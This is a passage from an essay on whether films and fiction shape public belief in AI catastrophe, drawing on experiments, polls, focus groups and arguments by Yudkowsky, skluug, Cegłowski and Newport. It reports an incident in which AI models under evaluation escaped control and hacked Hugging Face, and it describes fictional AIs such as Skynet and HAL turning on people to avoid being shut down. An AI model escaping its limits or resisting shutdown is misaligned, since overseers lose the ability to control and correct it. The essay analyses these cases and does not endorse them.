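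Across the three experiments, *The Hunger Games* raised the average rating of armed rebellion from 20 to 27, of violent protest from 21 to 27, and of damage to property from 28 to 34. The rating of civil disobedience, which people already found fairly acceptable, did not change. When Jones and Paris summarised the work for Good Authority, they described increases of seven to eight percentage points. These points are distances on the slider, not the share of participants who changed sides. The average participant still placed armed rebellion much nearer to "never" than to "always".

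The later experiments tested rival explanations. Violent car chases from the *Fast and Furious* films produced no significant increase, so on-screen violence alone was not enough. In the third experiment, one group read and watched real news about Thai protesters facing water cannons and tear gas. Ratings of violent protest were 7 points higher after the fiction than after the news. But the fiction group's ratings of both violent protest and armed rebellion were only 5 points higher than those of people who had seen nothing. Neither difference was statistically significant, even on the lenient one-sided test Jones and Paris used. The evidence that fiction has an effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has a larger effect than news.

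Participants were judging what is right rather than predicting what will happen. The third experiment also asked how effective violent action is, which is closer to a prediction. The average rating was 41 after the fiction and 38 in the control group, a difference well within chance. The moral ratings in that experiment did not differ reliably from the control group's either, so it does not prove that stories change moral views but not factual ones. Jones and Paris also tested the common fear that dystopias make people cynical. Trust in politicians was 39 among those who had read and watched *The Hunger Games* and 37 among those who had not.

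### Recent experiments with texts about AI

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have assigned an AI film or story at random and then measured how probable people think AGI or an AI catastrophe is. Two have used non-fiction in a similar way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), whose title uses slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, randomly gave AI experts one of four passages. One came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of very rapid AI progress, which the researchers chose as a vivid and emotionally powerful scenario of the near future. Two were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

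This design can show whether experts respond differently to the four passages, but not whether storytelling causes any difference, because Aschenbrenner's text also differs from the others in author, arguments and date. Presenting the same claims as a story and as a list would better isolate the effect of storytelling.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed members of the public before and after they read a randomly assigned packet about AI. Most packets described an AI system, either as if it were a person or in plainer terms. A fifth packet, labelled "Doomsday", consisted of articles about severe risks to society. The researchers in Norwich also surveyed people before and after, but they did not randomly assign who watched *The Day After Tomorrow*. Doing so would have settled much of the argument about that film. Nobody seems to have combined the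 two methods yet with a film about AI.

### Presidents and diplomats who watched a film

Much of the belief that films are powerful rests on stories about individual officials. The best-documented story is about *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory*, Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David in June 1983 and a few days later asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, whether that could happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

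In this case, the steps can be traced from the film to a question, then to an inquiry, and then to a policy. The film very probably prompted the question. But Vessey's answer gave Reagan his grounds for believing in the danger, and if Vessey had found nothing, the film would not have led to a policy. The sequence also doesn't show whether officials who already knew about the weakness would have obtained a similar directive a year or two later without the film.

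Reagan's reaction to *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, is better evidence that the film affected his mood than that it changed his policy. He saw it in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In the same entry he concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent, which was already his policy. He signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to abolish a class of nuclear missiles in 1987, but that was four years later and with a different Soviet leader. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* also traces his fear of nuclear war back at least to his 1980 campaign.

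Joe Biden's case is even weaker evidence of a film's influence. In October 2023, as Biden signed an executive order on AI, his deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that the president had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried before, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Reed left open the possibility that Biden was already worried, and the White House had summoned the heads of the leading AI companies in May, two months before the film came out.

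In November 2017, campaigners at the United Nations in Geneva showed diplomats *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny drones that hunt people down. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons there since 2014, so the film cannot have started the debate. It may have made some delegates more supportive of a ban, but nobody surveyed them before and after the screening.

All four anecdotes also reached the public because something happened after an official watched a film. Presidents watch many films, and no one writes about the ones that changed nothing. Experiments have a different limitation, since an average effect near zero is compatible with a large effect on one viewer, who could be someone in command of an army.

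### The proposal for an AGI blockbuster

Some people who worry about AI want to use film deliberately to influence the public. *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the public knows only "Terminator-style dangers" and dismisses them as silly. It proposes a realistic film that opens with the clumsy chatbots of 2025 and speeds up until humanity dies in the last few minutes. The film would feature thinly disguised real companies and no old-style killer robots. The post suggests that such a film may be the only way to change public opinion, and bases its case on four precedents.

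The post credits *The Day After Tomorrow* with raising the perception of risk and changing policy priorities and "voting patterns". Leiserowitz did report higher perceived risk and stronger support for climate policy, but the voting difference he found was in the intentions viewers reported in a survey, not in actual votes. The post also leaves out the British and German audiences, whose belief in climate change weakened, which is the most awkward result in the literature for a campaign that wants people to think a danger is real.

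The second precedent is *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary. The post says that it made people more willing to cut emissions, but that such changes fade unless something renews them. Opinion polls show little sign of a national shift. Big Think reported that American views changed very little in the two years after the premiere, although people who were already concerned came to feel more strongly. Common Dreams (2009) reported that confidence in climate science even appeared to decline in the following years. These polls count against the idea that one successful film will shift public opinion, but they cannot rule out an effect on the minority who saw Gore's film, and other events may have pushed opinion down.

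The post's other two examples are *The Day After* and *Slaughterbots*, and it overstates the influence of both. It says that *Slaughterbots* "led to policy debates about autonomous weapons and subsequent regulations", but those debates began more than three years before the film came out, and the post doesn't name the regulations.

The plan addresses one cause of the German result. If viewers lose confidence in a forecast because the film version looks nothing like what they expected, a film that begins in a familiar present and proceeds in small steps should lower their confidence less. But a realistic film also includes dates, companies and methods of killing, and each gives a sceptical viewer something specific to reject.

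Film and television studios are already making stories about rogue AI without campaigners' money. Replies to the post mention two such thrillers in production, and in the new legal drama *Cupertino* an AI with a human face wants its maker's safety team rehired to prevent an apocalypse. Alex Cranz, in The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026), complains that the series repeats a fear spread by the AI industry, but presents no evidence of how the series affects audiences. Researchers could measure this by showing a few episodes to a random half of a sample and asking everyone, a day and a month later, to estimate the probability of several outcomes.

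## How often doubters call AI catastrophe science fiction, and what moved them in 2026

The proposal for an AGI blockbuster assumes that the public dismisses AI catastrophe as a *Terminator* plot. Some published essays do dismiss AGI as science fiction, but a 2023 survey better shows how often ordinary doubters do. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers asked 1,101 American adults about a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, that calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, as it does pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In the 2023 sample, 342 people disagreed, and the researchers sorted their written explanations into themes.

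| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| Not yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| Control | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| Benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
| Not capable | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
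| Science fiction | 2.9% | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |
| Not physical | 0.6% | "how it could possibly achieve it without a physical body" |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one answer could fall under several themes. For example, 7.9% of these people mentioned other priorities and also said AI was not a threat yet.

The 2.9% who mentioned science fiction were about ten people, or roughly 1% of everyone surveyed. With so few answers, the true figure among similar doubters could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 5.3%. Some of these respondents thought films had frightened other people, but one wrote that a topic's popularity in fiction does not make it likely to happen. That is a reason not to count films as evidence for the danger, but it does not make the danger less likely.

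### What the count can miss

The statement's wording helped make other priorities the top reason for disagreeing. It is about what the world should prioritise and mentions nuclear war and pandemics, which led many people to answer that one or the other was worse. Others brought up climate change. Someone could disagree for this reason and still think extinction from AI is quite possible.

Many Americans do seem to hold both views. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. Of these voters, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, left AI out of their top two. The title's "don't care" goes too far, since people can care about issues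 outside their top two, but the poll does show that people's priorities reveal little about how likely they think extinction is.

The coding rules also kept the science-fiction figure low. Lance Bush coded the answers and David Moss checked them, and they counted only what people explicitly wrote. An answer such as "AI is nothing to worry about" would not have counted as "not extinction", although it implies that AI won't cause extinction. One respondent wrote of "catastrophic fairy tales", and Moss's write-up lists that answer in the "control" category. People who objected that AI has no body or no emotions may have been picturing a film robot, but they did not say so.

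Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know why they hold a view and may work out a reason only when someone asks. A person could feel that an AI takeover sounds like a film and then write that it won't happen soon. About 80 respondents said AI would not cause extinction. If one in eight of them had a film in mind without mentioning it, that would add ten people and double the science-fiction figure. Answering a person's stated objection also might not change their mind, because they may have several others.

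The researchers coded only the answers of people who disagreed. Anyone convinced of the danger by a film would probably have agreed with the statement, so the 2.9% cannot show whether films mostly raise or lower belief. The same question might also produce fewer "not yet" answers today, because AI systems can do far more now. One "not yet" respondent pointed out that Siri could not reliably take dictation, and another that AI was only rewriting information.

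### The weakest theme in a message test

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked at which warnings about AI would make people act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival). Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked from each set the message most likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition, and the one least likely to. A message scored above zero if people picked it as most likely more often than as least likely.

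Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed them fourth.

These scores are relative. A respondent who found all four messages in a set convincing still had to put one last, so a theme can score lowest without putting anyone off. The test also measured willingness to act rather than belief. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

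The paper offers three psychological explanations for the weak result. People avoid reminders of their own death, so they push away a message about everyone dying. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly accelerating AI feel unrealistic. And they engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. On this third point, the paper argues that *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* give audiences something to picture but may also leave the impression that an AI takeover belongs with superhero villains rather than in serious policy debate.

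The message test cannot show which explanation is right, because the researchers did not vary how much a message dwelt on death, growth or films. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI. Their results also suggest that the first explanation is incomplete, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well even though they too bring death to mind. A film is unlikely to have caused that, since the test ran just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a thriller about a nuclear missile.

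Telling a story did not help much in this test. The message that most lowered the mental-health theme's results was a one-sentence story about a user whose AI therapist "made me doubt what's even real anymore". This is weak evidence against the power of stories in general, because readers can't become absorbed in a single sentence.

Nuclear war is also an abstract threat to humanity, and Trippenbach and colleagues believe that *The Day After* did mobilise people against it. Their explanation for the difference is that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI should become more convincing once something similar has happened, even on a much smaller scale.

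### Company leaders' warnings and a real incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was evaluating had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). The news came shortly before a series of focus groups on AI risk, and the organisers rewrote their script to include it.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of tests in which participants turned a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions to a script. The rounds took place on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious, a messaging firm that also helps run the monthly discussions behind NPR's *5 takeaways from a year of listening to swing voters* (2026), ran the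 groups to find a persuasive case for safety rules. Its script began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then covered future catastrophes and finally regulation.

The argument in the July script was that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants supported six specific safety policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the policy answers alone would not have shown that the argument failed.

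Engagious does not say why conservatives were unmoved. They may have seen the warnings as self-serving. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of American adults said that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. But Gallup (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than any other political group to trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, at 35%, down from 41% a year earlier. That trust could itself weaken a warning, because people who expect companies to behave responsibly have less reason to fear what they build. Conservatives may also simply have disliked the three men.

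For the August groups, the firm replaced the three leaders with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. According to Engagious, this had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants had treated the future dangers as conjecture in July but found them plausible in August. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

They also began to name films and series, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *I, Robot*, *The Terminator*, *Mission: Impossible* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. The doubters who mentioned films in 2023 did so to dismiss the danger, and many of the Budapest students found an image less credible once they recognised it from a film. In the August groups, people brought up films while the discussion as a whole moved towards taking the danger seriously. People can therefore make the same comparison whether they believe in the danger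 or doubt it. Engagious does not say whether those who named films were also the ones who changed their minds.

Participants rejected some dramatic claims about AI. Engagious also tested an optimistic script that opposed the safety case, and many did not believe its promises of greatly improved health, longer lives and more food. At least in the firm's account, no event comparable to the Hugging Face incident supported those forecasts, so the comparison between the two August scripts was uneven.

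### Several changes in one script

The incident was new in August, but so was the script's open acknowledgement that AI risk sounded like "science fiction" and "Hollywood". Engagious suggests that this acknowledgement may be why participants named so many films. It might also have made the risk more believable, if people who were about to object that it sounded like a film felt the speaker had already addressed that. Or it might have made the script less convincing, but the incident more than offset the effect.

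The script had also dropped the leaders' warnings and replaced the claim that AI was "making people dumber" with the more successful claim that it was dehumanizing. No group heard the old script in August for comparison, and the firm reports neither dial scores nor the number of participants. If the August participants were different people, they may also have been easier to persuade.

General news coverage is a less likely explanation. The incident was already public a week before the July groups met, yet most of the August participants had not heard of it. News coverage did include comparisons with fiction that no script had prompted, however. A reporter for Fortune (2026), who was reading a printout of Hugging Face's account of the hack in public, called it "my strange, stapled sci-fi novel".

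The incident probably did more to change people's minds than the remark about Hollywood, because they learned something new about AI from it. In the survey experiments on autonomous weapons, facts about the weapons changed attitudes, but calling them "killer robots" made no detectable difference. The results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also fit this explanation. After the Harvard event on AI risk, 60% of the audience members who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, but none of the self-described experts did. Neither result shows how large the incident's effect was.

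It was reasonable for participants to become somewhat more worried. Suppose a listener had put the chance of an AI system ever acting outside its makers' control at 20%, and the chance of a catastrophe if that happened at 10%, for an overall risk of 2%. The incident raises the first number to nearly 100%, but it should also lower the second, because the original 10% covered every kind of loss of control, including much worse ones than this one, which people noticed and dealt with. Leaving the second number unchanged would wrongly raise the overall risk to 10%. Engagious did not ask for probabilities, so nobody knows whether its participants made this adjustment.

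National polls also don't show whether the incident changed people's minds. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in September that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. That figure isn't comparable to the 27% in Jain's poll before the incident, because those people had called extinction likely, and a person can see a moderate risk of something unlikely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a possible threat to human survival, which measures worry rather than belief that extinction is likely. The September poll also followed new warnings from people in the AI industry, so even asking an identical question before and after the summer could not have isolated the incident's effect.

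### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could randomly assign people to one of four versions of the script. Two would describe the incident, and two would replace it with an equally long news item about something else. Within each pair, one version would acknowledge that the risk sounds like Hollywood and the other would not. Everything else would stay the same, including whether any company leaders appear. Afterwards, everyone would estimate the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI acting outside human control before a fixed date. Suppose the averages came out as follows (the figures are invented):

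| | Other news item | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of Hollywood | 10% | 16% |
| Hollywood acknowledged | 8% | 20% |

The average effect of each change would be

incident: [(16 − 10) + (20 − 8)] / 2 = 9 points

acknowledgement: [(8 − 10) + (20 − 16)] / 2 = 1 point

The second average is small because the acknowledgement lowers credence by 2 points when the incident is absent and raises it by 4 points when the incident is included. Such a result would mean that mentioning Hollywood makes a prediction less credible on its own but more credible when the speaker can point to a real case. Engagious compared something like the top-left version with the bottom-right one. In this example they differ by 10 points, and nobody could tell from those two numbers alone which change was responsible.

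The experiment would need far more people than a focus group. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 1,200 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 4 points. The researchers would need about 4,900 for the same chance of detecting a 4-point difference between the acknowledgement's effect with the incident and its effect without it.

Wilson had found it hard to persuade friends and family that the risk was more than "far-fetched science fiction". In a small pilot study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson randomly gave 100 Americans one of four texts. One reported experts' warnings, two explained the danger through arguments or an analogy, and one told a story about people gradually losing control of AI. The story produced the largest average increase in concern, 1.88 on Wilson's scale against 1.24 for the weakest text, but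 differences this large among the four texts would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Of all readers, 79% said they had become more concerned, but they were judging their own change after reading, and no group went without a text.

Asking for the probability both before and after the script would avoid relying on people's memory of their earlier views. The researchers could also add a check like the one in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, which uses a "Doomsday" packet to check that a single reading session can shift opinions enough for the survey to detect. Without such a check, a finding of no effect could mean either that the Hollywood remark makes no difference or that the questions were too crude to detect its effect.

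A fifth version of the script could test whether it matters that the incident really happened. It would tell a similar story of an AI escaping and hacking a company, clearly labelled as a film plot. A story labelled fiction affected Green and Brock's readers about as much as one labelled news. If the same holds here, the film plot should raise credence almost as much as the real incident, and the August participants may have been responding more to a vivid story than to evidence. If only the real incident raises credence, they were treating it as evidence.

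## Whether resemblance to a film counts for or against a forecast

People can learn something about AI from the Hugging Face incident because it happened. *The Terminator* is fiction, yet people cite it both to support forecasts about AGI and to mock them. Whether they should depends on whether the film is evidence, and films could change people's minds without being evidence of anything.

### Yudkowsky's argument against fictional evidence

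Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, set out the best-known objection in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). The fallacy is treating events in a story as if they were observations of the world. Yudkowsky complains that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, people answer with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

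Yudkowsky begins with how stories are made. Authors invent futures that will hold an audience, so we can't learn about likely futures from their stories the way a pollster learns about the electorate by interviewing voters at random. Authors also have to settle the details they narrate, whereas a forecaster can spread probability over several outcomes and admit ignorance about the rest. Yudkowsky parodies a story told like a forecast, in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. People then refer to all of a story's separate guesses by one short name, such as "*The Matrix*", and the guesses start to feel like a single idea.

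A story also determines which possibilities people consider. Yudkowsky explains this in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds of a claim. A scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* might start with odds of about 2^100 to 1 against it. After 98 bits of evidence, the odds against it are 4 to 1, a probability of 20%, and only seven more bits raise the probability to about 97%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to single out the scenario from the alternatives, and anyone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step. Starting there also narrows the discussion. People who picture a war between humans and robots ask who will win, and may never ask how many kinds of artificial mind are possible or whether a superintelligence would need to fight a war.

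Finally, Yudkowsky argues that films influence even people who know the stories are invented. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But people still point out that smart machines led to nuclear war in the films, in the tone they might use about a real war on another planet. In his words, the film "is not believed, but it is available". He caught himself doing something similar when someone cited a character with rather weak abilities in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that linking brains to computers adds little intelligence. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending a fictional character's abilities.

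The points about how authors choose stories and how stories narrow a discussion rest mostly on logic. The last point is a claim about psychology, which Green and Brock's results support but the Budapest interviews partly count against. Yudkowsky's question about how much "havoc" a two-hour film can wreak on a person's judgement implies a much larger effect than experiments have found.

His logic also applies to people who reject a forecast because it resembles a film. Someone who answers a warning about AI with "that's just *The Terminator*" has taken the scenario from the film, and may never find out whether the speaker meant a different one.

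### Good-story bias

Yudkowsky quotes a 2002 paper on existential risks in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films, television and novels. If so, they will overestimate the likelihood of scenarios that make a good story, a tendency he called good-story bias. Few films show humanity dying out with no warning and no heroes, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch. That outcome therefore seems far-fetched, even though it may be much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots.

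Bostrom would correct for good-story bias by moving probability from dramatic scenarios to dull ones, and he thought the total for all existential risks might even rise. Suppose a reader gives 6% to extinction in a robot war and 2% to a quiet extinction caused by AI. After the correction, the reader might give 2% to the war and 6% to the quiet version. The total is still 8%, so the bias is a reason to doubt the war scenario without being a reason to doubt the overall danger.

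Bostrom conjectured the bias but did not test it. German audiences became less certain of climate change after seeing it dramatized in *The Day After Tomorrow*, which suggests that the bias does not always work as he supposed.

### What *The Terminator* shares with the serious argument

Many people who worry about AI dislike the comparison with *The Terminator*. In March 2021, on the podcast The Weeds, the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from the second film and asked fellow journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger was real. Piper answered that AI risk did not look much like the film, and that stories about robots that loathe humanity had damaged work on the problem.

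Effective Altruism Forum member skluug disagreed in a 2022 essay, *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, arguing that the film and the serious argument rest on the same two premises: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and the AI may not share their goals.

Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator*, doesn't hate anyone, as skluug points out. It therefore doesn't fit the usual complaint that film machines are malicious, while researchers fear machines that harm people in pursuit of some other aim. In the first film it concludes that all people are a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them. This is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as staying switched on. HAL in *2001: A Space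 Odyssey* similarly turns on its crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission.

Other parts of the film do not match, since most of it is about a time-travelling cyborg assassin. Its machines are not much cleverer than people, so the war is roughly the fair fight that an action film needs. skluug thinks this difference makes the real danger "worse than Terminator". The film also shows a single system taking over suddenly, which fits Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenarios better than those in which society comes to depend on many AI systems that then fail.

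The robot soldiers are also unlikely. In *Domination*, Matthew Butterick calls the idea the "Skynet fallacy", because an AI that wanted to defeat humanity would have simpler and cheaper methods than manufacturing humanoids. He was responding to an American congressman who defended light regulation by saying that AI's possible harms did not include "an army of evil robots". The congressman may well be right about the robots, but that does not rule out an AI using simpler methods to defeat humanity.

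Yglesias discusses skluug's essay in *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022). He sees the resemblance in Skynet's offscreen decision to start a nuclear war rather than in the androids that fill most of the running time. He also finds the series' politics realistic. Its heroes try to prevent the catastrophe by destroying one research programme, but the third film reveals that they only delayed it. Yglesias thinks this is right because rival armies would keep developing the technology.

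Yglesias's argument for using the films in public is weaker. Some AI researchers who see no danger blame *The Terminator* for public fears, and he takes their annoyance as a sign that worried researchers should embrace the film. But the researchers who see no danger could be annoyed because the films mislead people. Yglesias also concedes that he isn't sure how much public awareness of the problem matters.

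The writer skluug argues that denying AI risk's resemblance to *The Terminator* is dishonest and likely to backfire. Listeners who are told that the two are nothing alike, and then hear about a machine wiping out humanity, may suspect that they have misunderstood or that the speaker is hiding something. This reaction is plausible, but the claim is untested.

People who have worked at the same AI company disagree about this too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction", which he thought made a backlash inevitable. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". In a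 Fox interview quoted by The Daily Wire, Coxon called the technology "basically out of science fiction". Both men think AI could be extremely dangerous, and they differ here only in how they talk about it.

Answering yes or no when someone asks whether an AGI scenario is like *The Terminator* will mislead some listeners, because some picture Skynet, the film's computer system, and others picture an android with a shotgun. Yglesias suggests answering "Basically!" and then explaining that the worry is about the computer, not the androids.

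### The sceptics' technical objections

Only about 3% of the doubters in the 2023 survey mentioned science fiction, but essayists bring it up more readily. Some critics have also compared the forecast *AI 2027* to science fiction. The better essays also raise objections unrelated to films.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk called *Superintelligence* in Zagreb in 2016, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* still recommended it in 2026. Cegłowski calls the computer that takes over the world a "staple scifi trope", but he says that because so many people take the scenario seriously, the rest of us have to take those people seriously. He then goes through the scenario's premises one by one.

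His technical objections include these:

- Nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether it can keep increasing.
- Intelligence does not guarantee power. Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier.
- Complex minds probably have complex motives, so a machine able to discuss Shakespeare might not devote itself to making paper clips.
- A brain has no separate part that a surgeon could keep improving to become an ever better surgeon, and AI may be just as interconnected.
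- Much of human ability belongs to civilisation and not to individuals. The best chip designers, stranded on an island, would need centuries to make a chip.

Each of these challenges a particular step towards superintelligence, so a defender of the forecast has something specific to answer. The first can also work against the sceptic. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects a single scale of intelligence, as Cegłowski does, but concludes that we should expect even very capable systems to sometimes fail at easy tasks. On its own, neither such a failure nor a brilliant test score would show whether a system has general intelligence.

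Parts of the talk are out of date. In 2016 Cegłowski could say that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment" with the technology of the time. Researchers have since been able to study what capable systems do when they escape their limits, in the Hugging Face case by accident.

In the second half of the talk, Cegłowski asks his audience to judge believers in AI risk from outside. He imagines visitors in robes who argue brilliantly that a UFO is coming. A listener who can't refute them may still be right to think they belong to a cult. He describes himself as very easy to persuade, and recalls driving home at night, terrified of aliens after listening to a radio show. He likens belief in AI risk to a religion, with an all-powerful being, a coming apocalypse and a constant need for money.

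This argument is stronger than it may sound. If clever people produce convincing cases for false and strange ideas almost as often as for true ones, then a convincing case is only weak evidence, and someone who loses a debate about superintelligence has good reason to change their mind very little. But weak evidence for a claim is not evidence against it, and we can't determine whether a UFO is coming from the robes of the people who predict it.

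Cegłowski's own opening example shows how calculation could settle such a question. Before the first atomic bomb test, someone asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The idea would have made a good film, but physicists calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. He points out that they could trust their calculation because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody understands minds that well. That lack of understanding also makes it hard to be confident that superintelligence will never arrive.

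More recently, after Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport replied that the systems in question consist of an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out and records the result. Newport considers such agents dangerous when companies give them hacking tools, remove most of the checks and leave them running for days, but he does not think they can become superintelligent on their own.

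The next day Newport published *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), which states that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. AI companies expect their models to design better models. Newport calls this idea an old "trope" that lets people discuss "sci-fi scenarios" without going into technical detail. So when he calls a scenario science fiction, he means that its argument is missing a step.

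Newport had made the same complaint in 2025, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, where he compared Yudkowsky to a scientist who lectures on fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus* without explaining how anyone will clone one. An AI safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied in the comments that if thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning the animal, and disagreed only about whether it would take five years or fifteen, people should certainly be discussing fences. The reply answers the analogy but does not explain how anyone would build superintelligence.

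In that essay, Newport claimed, as part of his evidence, that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations. This no longer holds, because AI systems now carry out large programming jobs. His broader claim, that nobody has shown how present systems would become superintelligent, does not depend on that evidence alone.

Academic critics have looked for similar gaps. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers made the danger depend on machines becoming conscious, and few discussed the infrastructure, institutions and companies that any such future would require. Those are real faults in a forecast, and a reader could find them without any knowledge of films. But the review left out the books and blog posts that Bareis and colleagues acknowledge dominate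 the debate. Their search also dates from September 2024, so it is a poor guide to the best arguments available now.

In all these cases, calling the forecast "science fiction" adds nothing to the objection about the missing step, which would be just as strong if nobody had ever made a film about AI.

### Testing the likeness with a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change someone's credence:

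likelihood ratio = P(observation if the claim is true) / P(observation if the claim is false)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Let the claim be that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the observation that a famous film shows one. A reader who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9. The result depends on the ratio:

| Likelihood ratio | New odds | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 9 | 5.3% |
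| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 to 9 | 18.2% |

If writers would tell the story whether or not it was going to happen, the ratio is near 1 and the reader should stay at 10%. They probably would, because a machine that turns on its makers provides a villain, a chase and a moral. *The Terminator* also features time travel, which viewers don't take as evidence that time machines are coming. Some writers of such stories reject the forecast. In a 2016 Boing Boing post, the science-fiction author Cory Doctorow praised Cegłowski's attack on these ideas and mentioned that he had co-written a novella about them.

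skluug disagrees, arguing that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really do so. Even if that is why they write them, the ratio could still be close to 1. Writers can see that something might happen both in a world where it later does and in one where people prevent it. The film therefore supports at most the modest claim that the idea is not absurd, and skluug's two premises support that more directly.

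A famous film about a catastrophe is weak evidence that one is coming if someone would probably have made such a film anyway. Suppose there was a 95% chance of such a film even if no catastrophe were coming. If a coming catastrophe made the film certain, the likelihood ratio would still be only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The film could therefore raise a reader's credence from 10% to at most 10.5%.

A film with the same plot is a reason to dismiss a forecast of AI catastrophe only if such films are less likely to be made in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one, which would put the likelihood ratio below 1. Cegłowski and Newport give no reason in their essays to believe that.

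If the ratio is 1, people should return to the credence they had before a film or a joke influenced it. Someone who started at 10% should go back to 10%, whether a frightening film has raised their credence to 20% or a joke about *The Terminator* has lowered it to 5%.

### When the ratio might differ from 1

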